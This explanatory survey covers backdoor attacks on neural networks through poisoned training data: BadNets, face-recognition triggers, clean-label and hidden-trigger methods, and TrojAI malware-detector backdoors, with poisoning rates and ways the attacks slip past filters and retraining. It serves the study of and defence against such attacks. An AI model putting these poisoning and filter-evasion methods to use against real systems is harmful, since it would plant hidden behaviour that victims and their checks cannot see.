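# Backdoor attacks through poisoned training data, and why they do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning

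## What a backdoor is and how training creates it

A backdoor attack alters a neural network's training data so that the trained network gives the output the attacker wants when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and behaves normally otherwise. For example, a program that reads road signs from a car's camera might be about as reliable as any rival program, but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of this kind for US street signs in *BadNets*.

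The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target output. The backdoor, which some authors call a trojan, is the link between them that the network learned in training. For images, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists as triggers faint patterns blended across the whole picture, slight geometric warps, and natural attributes such as a pair of glasses. In text, a trigger can be a phrase.

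### Supervised training and the poisoned objective

The simplest backdoors exploit supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that come with the right answer attached. The training set is a fixed list of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input and its label. The network is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output lies from the label: close to zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the list:

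$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so the software starts from some initial weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a handful of examples. The formula includes no check on whether a label is true, so a false label enters the average in the same way as a correct one.

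Data poisoning takes advantage of this. In the basic version the attacker takes some training images, applies the trigger to each (written $T(x)$), replaces the label with the target $t$, and adds the results to the list. If these examples make up a share $\rho$ of the enlarged list, the average loss splits into a clean part and a triggered part:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\;\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)}_{\text{clean examples}} \;+\; \rho\;\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, t\big)}_{\text{triggered examples}}$$

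This is the ordinary training objective with its terms sorted into two groups, so the victim's training code will minimise it without modification. The share $\rho$ is the poisoning rate. Papers differ slightly over the denominator. Abbasi and colleagues divide by the size of the original dataset, so a rate of 10% by their definition means that poisoned copies make up about 9.1% of the enlarged dataset.

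### Why one network can satisfy both parts

The two parts label stop signs differently, but they do not conflict because no input appears in both. Every stop sign labeled as a speed limit carries the sticker. A function that reads plain signs correctly and answers "speed limit" for any stop sign with a sticker therefore has low loss on both parts. Gu and colleagues describe this as two networks side by side, one reading the sign and the other looking for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the trigger detector override the sign reader. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user specifies the architecture, so the ordinary network must have enough capacity to do both.

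*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains why training readily finds this solution. In a mislabelled image with a trigger, only the trigger points to the assigned label, and it is an easy pattern to learn, so relying on it is the easiest way to reduce the loss on such images. A low poisoning rate gives these images little weight in the total loss, but that can be enough if the loss on clean images doesn't depend on how the network treats stickers.

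For example, suppose a classifier takes three pixels, computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, and answers "speed limit" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. The third pixel is black, $x_3 = 0$, in every clean picture, so $w_3$ has no effect on clean pictures and training on them does not constrain it. The trigger is a lit third pixel, $x_3 = 1$. If the first two terms never add up to less than $-5$, setting $w_3 = 6$ makes the score positive for every triggered picture without changing any answer on a clean picture.

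Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. If the genuine data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ input dimensions, a shift in any unused direction can serve as a trigger. If $d$ is also large enough compared with $s$, and the genuine classes are clearly separated, a randomly chosen direction works, so the attacker does not need to know what the genuine data look like.

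They measure the spare room by "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate sets of inputs, lying outside the genuine data, to which the available classifiers can attach any combination of labels while still classifying genuine data correctly. For an attack, the relevant sets are those a permitted trigger can produce. A backdoor meeting their definition is possible exactly when the capacity over those sets is at least one, and a capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once. In the linear example the capacity is at least $d - s$. It falls to zero for linear classifiers whose genuine data fill an entire convex region, because any shift of the boundary that changed the label of the triggered inputs would also misclassify genuine ones.

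By the same theorem, the number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers and on how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on how many clean examples the victim collects. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean data grows, and the attack still works.

These results hold under strong assumptions: two classes, a family of classifiers that contains a perfect one, and a learner that reaches zero error on its training set. Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity for linear classifiers and for simple functions on an interval, but not for deep networks. The evidence that deep networks have this capacity is empirical, though there is little dispute about it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, say these networks are easy to backdoor partly because they can memorise odd or poisoned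 samples with little loss of performance on the rest.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers test a classifier on held-out examples that it did not see in training. Evaluating a backdoor takes two separate measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the target output:

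$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t\big]$$

Even a harmless network scores above zero on the second figure if the triggered inputs include examples that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would have a success rate of 10%. Manoj and Blum avoid this by counting only inputs whose true label differs from the target.

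A test set without triggers measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, but not how often the trigger works. Two networks that differ only on signs with the trigger sticker will get identical scores on such a test set, however large it is. Training on poisoned data may slightly lower a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the user rarely has an honest copy to compare it with. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts any model whose accuracy is above a chosen threshold, which might come from prior experience, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract. A backdoor may be easier to detect if its trigger occurs naturally. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, for example, some test photographs may contain it by chance, and someone who looked closely at the resulting errors might discover the backdoor.

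### Attacks that resemble backdoors

An attacker plants a backdoor by interfering with a network's training, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness found in a network whose training was not tampered with. Researchers have used adversarial stickers to make networks misread stop signs, but they had to compute the stickers' patterns. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any sticker in advance and reuse it on many signs. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because the purpose of neural networks is to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially.

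Other poisoning attacks change the training data but plant no trigger. Availability poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs until the system is useless. In an early case, researchers added words common in legitimate mail to messages labelled as spam, and the filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, routine monitoring of accuracy usually catches such attacks. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers on only a few particular inputs, which the attacker does not modify. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require control over both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives.

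### Who can alter the data

Contributors, meaning anyone whose material ends up in a training set, have the most opportunity to plant a backdoor. Companies gather text and images from websites they do not control. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes one way to exploit this. The web domains that host parts of a large dataset sometimes expire, and whoever buys one decides what later downloads from it contain. Contributors control the inputs but not always the labels. For instance, when someone uploads a file to a malware-sharing service, antivirus software labels it. An attacker who cannot control the labels needs clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps a correct label.

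A labeller who can change labels but not images can still plant a backdoor by giving the target label to images that share a natural feature, such as a red car. That feature then becomes the trigger.

A hired trainer can do far more. Many organisations send their data and network design to an outside company and get back finished weights. That company can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. A supplier of pretrained models has similar freedom, and its customers may never see the original training data. When they download the network and adapt it to their own task, the backdoor may remain. Reese and colleagues also list employees with legitimate access and intruders on the shared cloud platforms where companies store their models as possible attackers.

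It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues record real poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-sharing service. In each case attackers manipulated a system that kept learning from what users sent it, which is quite different from planting a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet been seen in real-world attacks, and that scans of public model repositories had found no coordinated attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because Reese and colleagues also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

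### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of decisions in an environment and receives numerical scores for what happens. It isn't given a list of right answers. One example is an agent learning to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next, which here means the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The observation is what the agent receives, such as the image on the screen. The two can differ because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. At each step the agent chooses an action (up, down or stay) and receives a reward, say $+1$ for winning a point, $-1$ for losing one and $0$ the rest of the time. The policy $\pi$ is the function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network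 that assigns a probability to each available action.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent learns to maximise a running total of future rewards, called the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the present return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it adds about 0.00003, so it has almost no effect on the agent's behavior.

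The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\big]$$

In the second form, a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This value depends on the policy as well as the state, so a ball in midcourt is a good position for a skilled player but a poor one for a beginner.

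During training, the policy produces its own training data in a loop. It plays for a while, and the software records each observation, action, reward and next observation. An update then changes the network's weights to make actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The updated policy plays again, and the data change as it improves, because an agent that has learned to reach the ball gets into long rallies that a beginner never sees.

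This is online reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier experience, such as logs of human players, and does not interact with the environment during training.

The terms used to describe backdoors need only small changes to apply to agents. The trigger appears in what the agent observes, and the target output is a target action. Goldblum and colleagues give the examples of a symbol on the screen of an Atari game and a traffic pattern that leads a traffic-control system to cause congestion. The attack success rate is the share of triggered observations to which the agent responds with the target action. Benign return is what the agent earns when no trigger is present, and it replaces clean accuracy. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps, rather than examples, that are poisoned. An attacker can also falsify the agent's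 rewards, just as one can falsify a classifier's labels, which is called reward poisoning.

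## BadNets: stamped images with changed labels

Research on backdoors in neural networks largely starts with *BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues released in August 2017. They were concerned about outsourcing, since training a large image network could take weeks of computation and many users left the job to someone else. The attacker in *BadNets* is therefore the hired trainer, who can interfere with any part of the process. For the most part, though, Gu and colleagues only poisoned the training set and then trained the network as usual.

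### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training. Gu and colleagues took an ordinary network that classified 99.5% of test digits correctly and did not change its design. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

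BadNets planted the backdoor by the basic method of data poisoning. It added a stamped and relabelled copy of each image in a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the training set, and kept the originals. With 60,000 digits and $p = 0.1$, the 6,000 copies make up about 9.1% of the enlarged set.

BadNets reports that in some runs the training error did not settle until the step size or the number of images per update was changed. Making those changes requires control over training, which someone who only supplies data does not have.

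BadNets tested two ways of changing the labels. In the simpler one, stamped copies of one digit were given the label of another, so every stamped 1 might be labeled 5. This was repeated for all 90 such pairs. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of stamped test images. Its error on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below to 0.17 points above that of a network trained without poisoned data.

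The other scheme raised the label of every stamped digit by one, so a stamped 0 was labelled 1, a stamped 1 was labelled 2, and so on. This is harder to learn because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The network has to recognise the digit and then give the next one. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained on unpoisoned data, a difference too small to matter. Its error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%, so the attack worked on more than 99% of them.

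As the share of stamped images increased, the error on triggered digits fell and the error on clean digits rose. Gu and colleagues reported success with a share of 10%, which is large by the standards of later attacks.

BadNets also examines the weights in the first layer of this network, which has 16 filters. These are small grids of weights that slide across the image and each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge. In the backdoored networks, training appeared to have dedicated some of these filters to detecting the trigger, making them something like the separate trigger detector that the attacker was not allowed to add.

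### Traffic signs

The road-sign experiments were closer to a real application. The 8,612 images came from a camera on a car, and the network had to find each sign before classifying it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues digitally pasted the sticker into copies of training images, scaled it to fit the sign, and relabelled stop signs with the sticker as speed limits.

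BadNets trained a separate network for each of three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The networks classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. The loss was larger for clean speed-limit signs, where the bomb network got only 76.3% right, against 88.3% for the clean network. A user who checked each class separately, and knew what accuracy a clean network could reach, might have noticed the difference.

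Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. So a backdoor trained on digitally edited pictures can respond to a physical object. But one photograph is little evidence of how often it would do so in poor light, at a distance or from a moving car.

In another version of the attack, the network learned to give a random wrong answer whenever a sign had the yellow square on it. It classified 1.3% of those signs correctly, while a network trained on unpoisoned data classified 82.0% of them correctly.

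The sign networks had no early filters dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. They found a detector in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose a class. Three groups of neurons there were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

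### Whether the backdoor survives retraining

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive transfer learning, in which a user adapts a downloaded network to a related task. They adapted the backdoored US network to sort Swedish road signs into five classes, using only clean pictures. They kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained the three final layers from scratch, a popular approach at the time.

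The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. When the signs had the sticker, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6%. The other network's accuracy also fell, to 70.2%, because a sticker makes a sign a little harder to read. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 percentage points the new network lost.

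The backdoor survived because the user kept the layers that contained it. The neurons that had detected stickers on US signs also detected them on Swedish ones. But those neurons had been inactive throughout the retraining, so the new final layers were never trained to respond to them. The sticker now caused various mistakes instead of the one the attacker had chosen, and it caused fewer than before.

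The abstract of *BadNets* gives a more dramatic result, a 25% drop in accuracy, which required more than poisoned data. Before releasing the US network, the attacker also had to multiply the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor $k$, so that those neurons fired more strongly.

| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
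| Honest original | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, weights unchanged | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, $k = 10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, $k = 20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, $k = 100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The 25% comes from the row for $k = 20$, where accuracy with the sticker is 25 points below the honestly trained network's. Setting $k$ to 20 also noticeably lowers accuracy on clean signs, which might lead a careful user to reject the network. Someone who could only contribute training images could not make this change.

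An attacker with such a network could have distributed it without much difficulty. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained networks. They found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code that lets users verify that they have downloaded the file the author published. One popular entry had a checksum that did not match the file, and nobody had mentioned this in the 24 comments on its page.

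*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports that adapting pretrained networks is now routine and that many newer attacks are designed to survive it. Their success depends partly on the network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights of the final layers, and the defender retrains those layers on about 500 clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate stayed above 99% in two networks but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in a third.

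Backdoors with artificial triggers are much less likely to survive distillation, in which a user trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that such backdoors worked almost perfectly in the original networks and almost never in students distilled on clean images. This fits Gu and colleagues' observation that some neurons in their networks were inactive on clean images, since such neurons have no effect on the outputs that the student copies. The 2026 paper also presents a backdoor that relies on features already active in ordinary images, and this backdoor does carry over to the student.

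### An attacker who can only add data

In December 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker can only slip some labelled images into the training data, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker does not run the training, does not know the network's design and has never seen the rest of the data.

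Chen and colleagues used the example of face recognition, which some companies were using to control entry to buildings. The attacker wants the system to mistake an intruder for an employee with wide access. The dataset had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, and a network trained on unpoisoned data identified 97.8% of test faces correctly. They counted an answer as a match only if the network gave it a probability above 85%.

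The smallest attack used a single photograph as the trigger. Chen and colleagues made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as the target person and added them to the training set. In all ten trials, the trained network identified the photograph and every new noisy copy of it as the target person. This backdoor works for only one picture, and a trigger that worked on any face took more images. When they pasted a medium-sized pair of glasses onto 57 faces, about one training image in 10,000, the success rate reached around 90%. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, and other glasses did not set off the backdoor.

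The trigger can also be fainter in training than in use. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern of random noise $k$ into each face $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$ the pattern is hard to notice. After training on 115 such images, the network gave the target answer for 53.7% of faces with the pattern at the same strength, and for 97.4% at $\alpha = 0.5$. This suits an attacker who has to hide the pattern from people who check the training data but can later show the camera anything.

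Some triggers took many more images to learn. When the glasses in the training pictures were faint, 57 images were enough for medium or large purple sunglasses, but 57 images with large black-framed reading glasses gave a success rate of only 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pattern they tried had a success rate above 90%.

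They also ran a fuller physical test than the single Post-it photograph, photographing five friends from five angles in real sunglasses and then in real reading glasses. To test the backdoor on each person, they poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four and with digitally edited faces, because they had found that the attack needed both. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the backdoor to work in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned images. The backdoor worked less reliably with the reading glasses.

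Chen and colleagues then tried three defences, none of which stopped the attack. Counting the images of each person did not help, because the counts were very uneven even before the poisoning. Discarding the 5% of images that differed most from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. The third defence was to take a face network whose first 37 layers had been trained only on clean data and train just its last layer on the poisoned set. This reverses the Swedish experiment, in which the early layers were poisoned and the later data was clean. Some triggers then needed more poisoned images, with pasted sunglasses taking 230 to pass a 90% success rate. But five copies of a single photograph still worked every time, and 11 images with the noise pattern succeeded 99.9% of the time. Evidently, a network does not need neurons built for the trigger if its general-purpose features already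 respond to it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical account of why small numbers of poisoned images can be enough. They consider two classes of random points, a trigger that shifts a point by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and a poisoned share $\rho$. In a linear classifier, the poisoned points tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\rho\alpha$. A triggered input moves a distance $\alpha$ along that tilt, so the effect on the score grows with $\rho\alpha^2$. If the classifier also has a neuron that squares its input and is sensitive to the trigger's direction, the effect grows with $\rho\alpha^4$. Holding the effect constant gives the strength the trigger needs:

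$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{with trigger neuron}} \propto \rho^{-1/4}$$

With one hundredth as many poisoned examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while the other classifier needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Clean accuracy barely changes in either case because the loss shrinks with $\rho^2$.

The squaring neuron is an idealised version of the trigger detectors in *BadNets*. Seddik and Seddik assume for their proof that it lines up with the trigger as closely as possible. When they let training choose the neuron's direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, networks that learned their own features could be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with fixed features at every poisoning rate.

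### The weakness of wrong labels

Gu et al. and Chen et al. both relied on plainly wrong labels. Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign can see the mistake. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this as the drawback of using wrong labels to create a strong shortcut in training.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily a defender could find such images. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in the BadNets style and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They used that classifier to rank the whole training set by loss, with the least plausible labels first. The top 300 images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. The other 80 or so would remain in the dataset, but a person who sees 20 pictures with the same odd pattern and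 the same wrong label knows what to look for. The outlier filter that Chen and colleagues tried could not use the wrong labels as a clue, because it compared pictures only with the average picture.

Abbasi and colleagues write that changed-label attacks are often the easiest kind for automated filters to detect. But they warn that many poisoned images may escape detection in a very large, noisy and poorly curated dataset.

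Changed-label attacks are still the usual test for new defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defending against backdoors and found that the vast majority used only changed-label attacks, which it calls outdated. BadNets and the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues were the most common. Abad and colleagues also ran the BadNets attack on four newer network designs with no defence in place. Its average success rate was at least 99.9% on MNIST, 97–99% on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and 80–83% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack sometimes reduced clean accuracy more than it had on digits. On CIFAR-100, two of the four networks lost more than eight points, although some of the tests used poisoning rates as high as 20%.

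Turner and colleagues found that when stamped images keep their correct labels, the network learns from the picture itself and mostly ignores the trigger. An attacker who expects someone to check the labels therefore has to do more than leave them correct.

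## Clean-label poisoning: triggers in correctly labelled examples

If an attacker stamps a small pattern on some photographs of dogs and leaves them labelled "dog", the network relies little on the pattern, because it can classify these pictures by the ears and fur. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, stamping as many as 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in the target class, but the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets.

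The usual loss function shows why. It charges each example $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A training step on that example pushes up the label's score $z$ with a force of

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

If the network is already 99% sure that a stamped dog is a dog, the force is 0.01, and the weights that respond to the pattern hardly change. If the attacker stamps a cat and labels it "dog", the network's probability $p$ for "dog" might be 0.01, which makes the force 0.99, or 99 times as strong. An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs another way to make the force large.

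### Making the ordinary features less useful

Turner and colleagues made the pictures harder to recognise before stamping them. They took a separate network $g$ and changed each image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, in whatever way most increased that network's loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(g(x'),\, y\big)$$

This is a standard way to make adversarial examples, but here the altered images go into the training set. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person would still agree with the label. Changes that mislead one network often mislead others too, so the attacker does not need a copy of the victim's network. Once the dog's own features are weak or point to another class, the network can most easily learn to predict the label from the trigger.

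With 75 such images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the dataset), the success rate passed 50% for half of the ten classes. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change. Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned pictures of cars during training. It was as low as the loss on clean images, and often lower. The loss on the same pictures without the trigger stayed high throughout, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger to label them.

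The attack seems to work better when the ordinary features are misleading and not just missing. Adding a little random noise before the trigger made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker. Turner and colleagues suggest that very noisy pictures teach the network only a weak link between the trigger and the label, which decides the answer when there are no other features to use. If a picture's features point to the wrong class, the network has to learn to let the trigger outweigh them, as it must later when the trigger appears on a clear picture of a cat.

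The trigger in these first tests was an obvious black-and-white square in one corner, and it stopped working when the training software randomly cropped and flipped the images, as most training software does. Turner and colleagues therefore made the pattern fainter and put it in all four corners. This version needed about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the dataset. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, showing the trained network a full-strength trigger raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

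### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

A careful reviewer can still find a faint pattern in the corners. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) removed the trigger from the training data altogether. They assume the victim adapts a downloaded network by retraining only its final layer, which turns a list of features $f(x)$ into an answer.

One of their experiments paired coffee pots with Scottish deerhounds. The attacker starts with a photograph $t$ of a deerhound and a photograph $\tilde{s}$ of a coffee pot with the trigger pasted on it, and searches for a new image $z$:

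$$\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps the difference between each pixel of $z$ and the corresponding pixel of the deerhound photograph below $\varepsilon$, usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person therefore sees a deerhound, and "deerhound" is the correct label. But the final layer receives nearly the same numbers as it would from the coffee pot with the trigger. Training on $z$ therefore affects that layer as ordinary changed-label poisoning would, and it learns to output "deerhound" when it receives those numbers.

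Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, with 800 clean training images per class, and added 100 poisoned images to the target class. The poisoned images made up 5.9% of all the images used in retraining, though the researchers describe them as about 12.5% of the target data. The trigger was a coloured patch covering less than 2% of the picture. The retrained networks classified 98.2% of clean images correctly. On source images with the trigger, their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for networks retrained on clean data. The BadNets method, with the same number of visibly stamped and mislabelled images, reduced accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

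The comparison favours the hidden trigger because the layers that compute $f$ never changed. In another test, Saha and colleagues matched features from an earlier layer. The attack was weaker when the victim retrained more layers: accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% with one layer retrained and 64.6% with three. The attack was also weaker with more classes. In a 1,000-class network, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%.

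*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack does not work at all on networks trained from scratch, whose features form only during training. It instead uses gradient matching, in which the attacker alters correctly labelled images until they push the network's weights in roughly the direction that mislabelled images containing the trigger would. This was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on such networks. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) used related methods to make real objects act as triggers for face and animal classifiers. In some difficult physical settings, these attacks outperformed the changed-label attacks tested for comparison.

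### Malware detectors in the TrojAI programme

In image research, the attacker usually keeps the labels correct to avoid being noticed. Someone attacking a malware detector often can't change the labels, because antivirus software assigns them. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, far more than they can collect or inspect themselves, so many get files from services that accept them from anyone. An attacker can submit harmless files that contain a trigger to these services. Once enough of those files have reached a company's training set, the attacker can put the same trigger in malware.

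The TrojAI programme built detectors with this kind of backdoor so that research teams could practise finding them. Reese and colleagues report that the first such round used 9,000 benign and 10,982 malicious PDF files from the public Contagio collection. The detectors were small neural networks with two to seven layers. Their input was 135 numbers describing each file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects, rather than the file itself.

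To choose a trigger, the TrojAI team first applied SHAP to a clean detector. SHAP estimates how far each feature pushes a prediction towards one answer or the other. The team picked 3 to 30 of the most influential features and fixed a value for each, using either the most common values in the dataset or the least common. They then wrote these values into the descriptions of some benign files without changing their labels.

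Altered numbers in a table can easily describe a file that could not exist. The team therefore used Mimicus, a PDF research tool, to check that each altered description could be turned back into a valid document, and discarded any that failed. They then trained new detectors on the poisoned data. The round had 360 models, and according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, half of the 120 given to the research teams for training had a backdoor.

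Nobody made these benign files harder to classify, so the explanation for the dog example does not apply here. Severi and colleagues, who published this way of choosing triggers, describe the attack as a contest over one region of the feature space. If the trigger uses rare values, few other files lie near the poisoned ones, so there is little evidence against treating everything in that region as harmless. Common values make the poisoned files less conspicuous, but many ordinary files then also influence how the detector treats the region.

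Reese and colleagues do not report a poisoning rate or success rate for the PDF round. Severi and colleagues ran a similar attack on Contagio files, using a trigger of 30 features against a detector made of many decision trees. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, the detector caught an average of 21% of the triggered malicious files that it would otherwise have recognised. At lower poisoning rates, the results varied widely between runs.

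Severi and colleagues found that their attack on a Windows malware detector was much weaker when they had to produce real files. The training set had 600,000 files, each described by 2,351 features. When the attacker could set any feature, 6,000 poisoned files with an eight-feature trigger reduced detection of triggered malware to below 3%. They then wrote a tool to edit programs, but it could safely change only 17 of the features. In a test limited to those features, with the same number of poisoned files and the same method of choosing the trigger, the detector still caught 56% of triggered malware.

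An edited file can also be valid but no longer work. Severi and colleagues ran edited programs in an isolated environment and found that the harmless ones always kept their harmless label, as clean-label poisoning requires. But only 61–66% of the malware they had successfully edited was still malicious. TrojAI's check on PDFs was easier to pass, because it established only that a document could exist.

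The attacker also has to trade strength for concealment. When the defender looked only at the 32 most important features, a standard filter for unusual data found all 6,000 files carrying the stronger Windows trigger. The same filter found only 204 of the 6,000 files carrying a different trigger, which copied a combination of values already common among harmless programs. That trigger was much weaker, though, since the detector still caught 83% of the malware that carried it.

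TrojAI repeated the exercise on other kinds of data, each of which limited what an attacker could change. For Android apps, the trigger could alter only the permissions and hardware components listed in an app's manifest, a settings file that is easy to edit without changing the code. For network traffic, the detectors treated the first 784 bytes of a session as a 28-by-28 greyscale picture. The trigger could change only the packets' contents, so that the headers, which route the packets, remained valid.

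### What correct labels cost the attacker

Turner and colleagues also repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 mislabelled images were enough for a very high success rate. The less visible form of their own attack needed about four times as many. According to Abbasi and colleagues, clean-label attacks also typically take more computation, and either more knowledge of the victim's network or extra data to build a substitute for it. *WICKED ODDITIES* attributes part of the inefficiency of early clean-label attacks to choosing images at random, since some images contribute much more to the attack than others. But many methods for choosing the best images require the whole labelled training set, which an outside contributor is unlikely to have.

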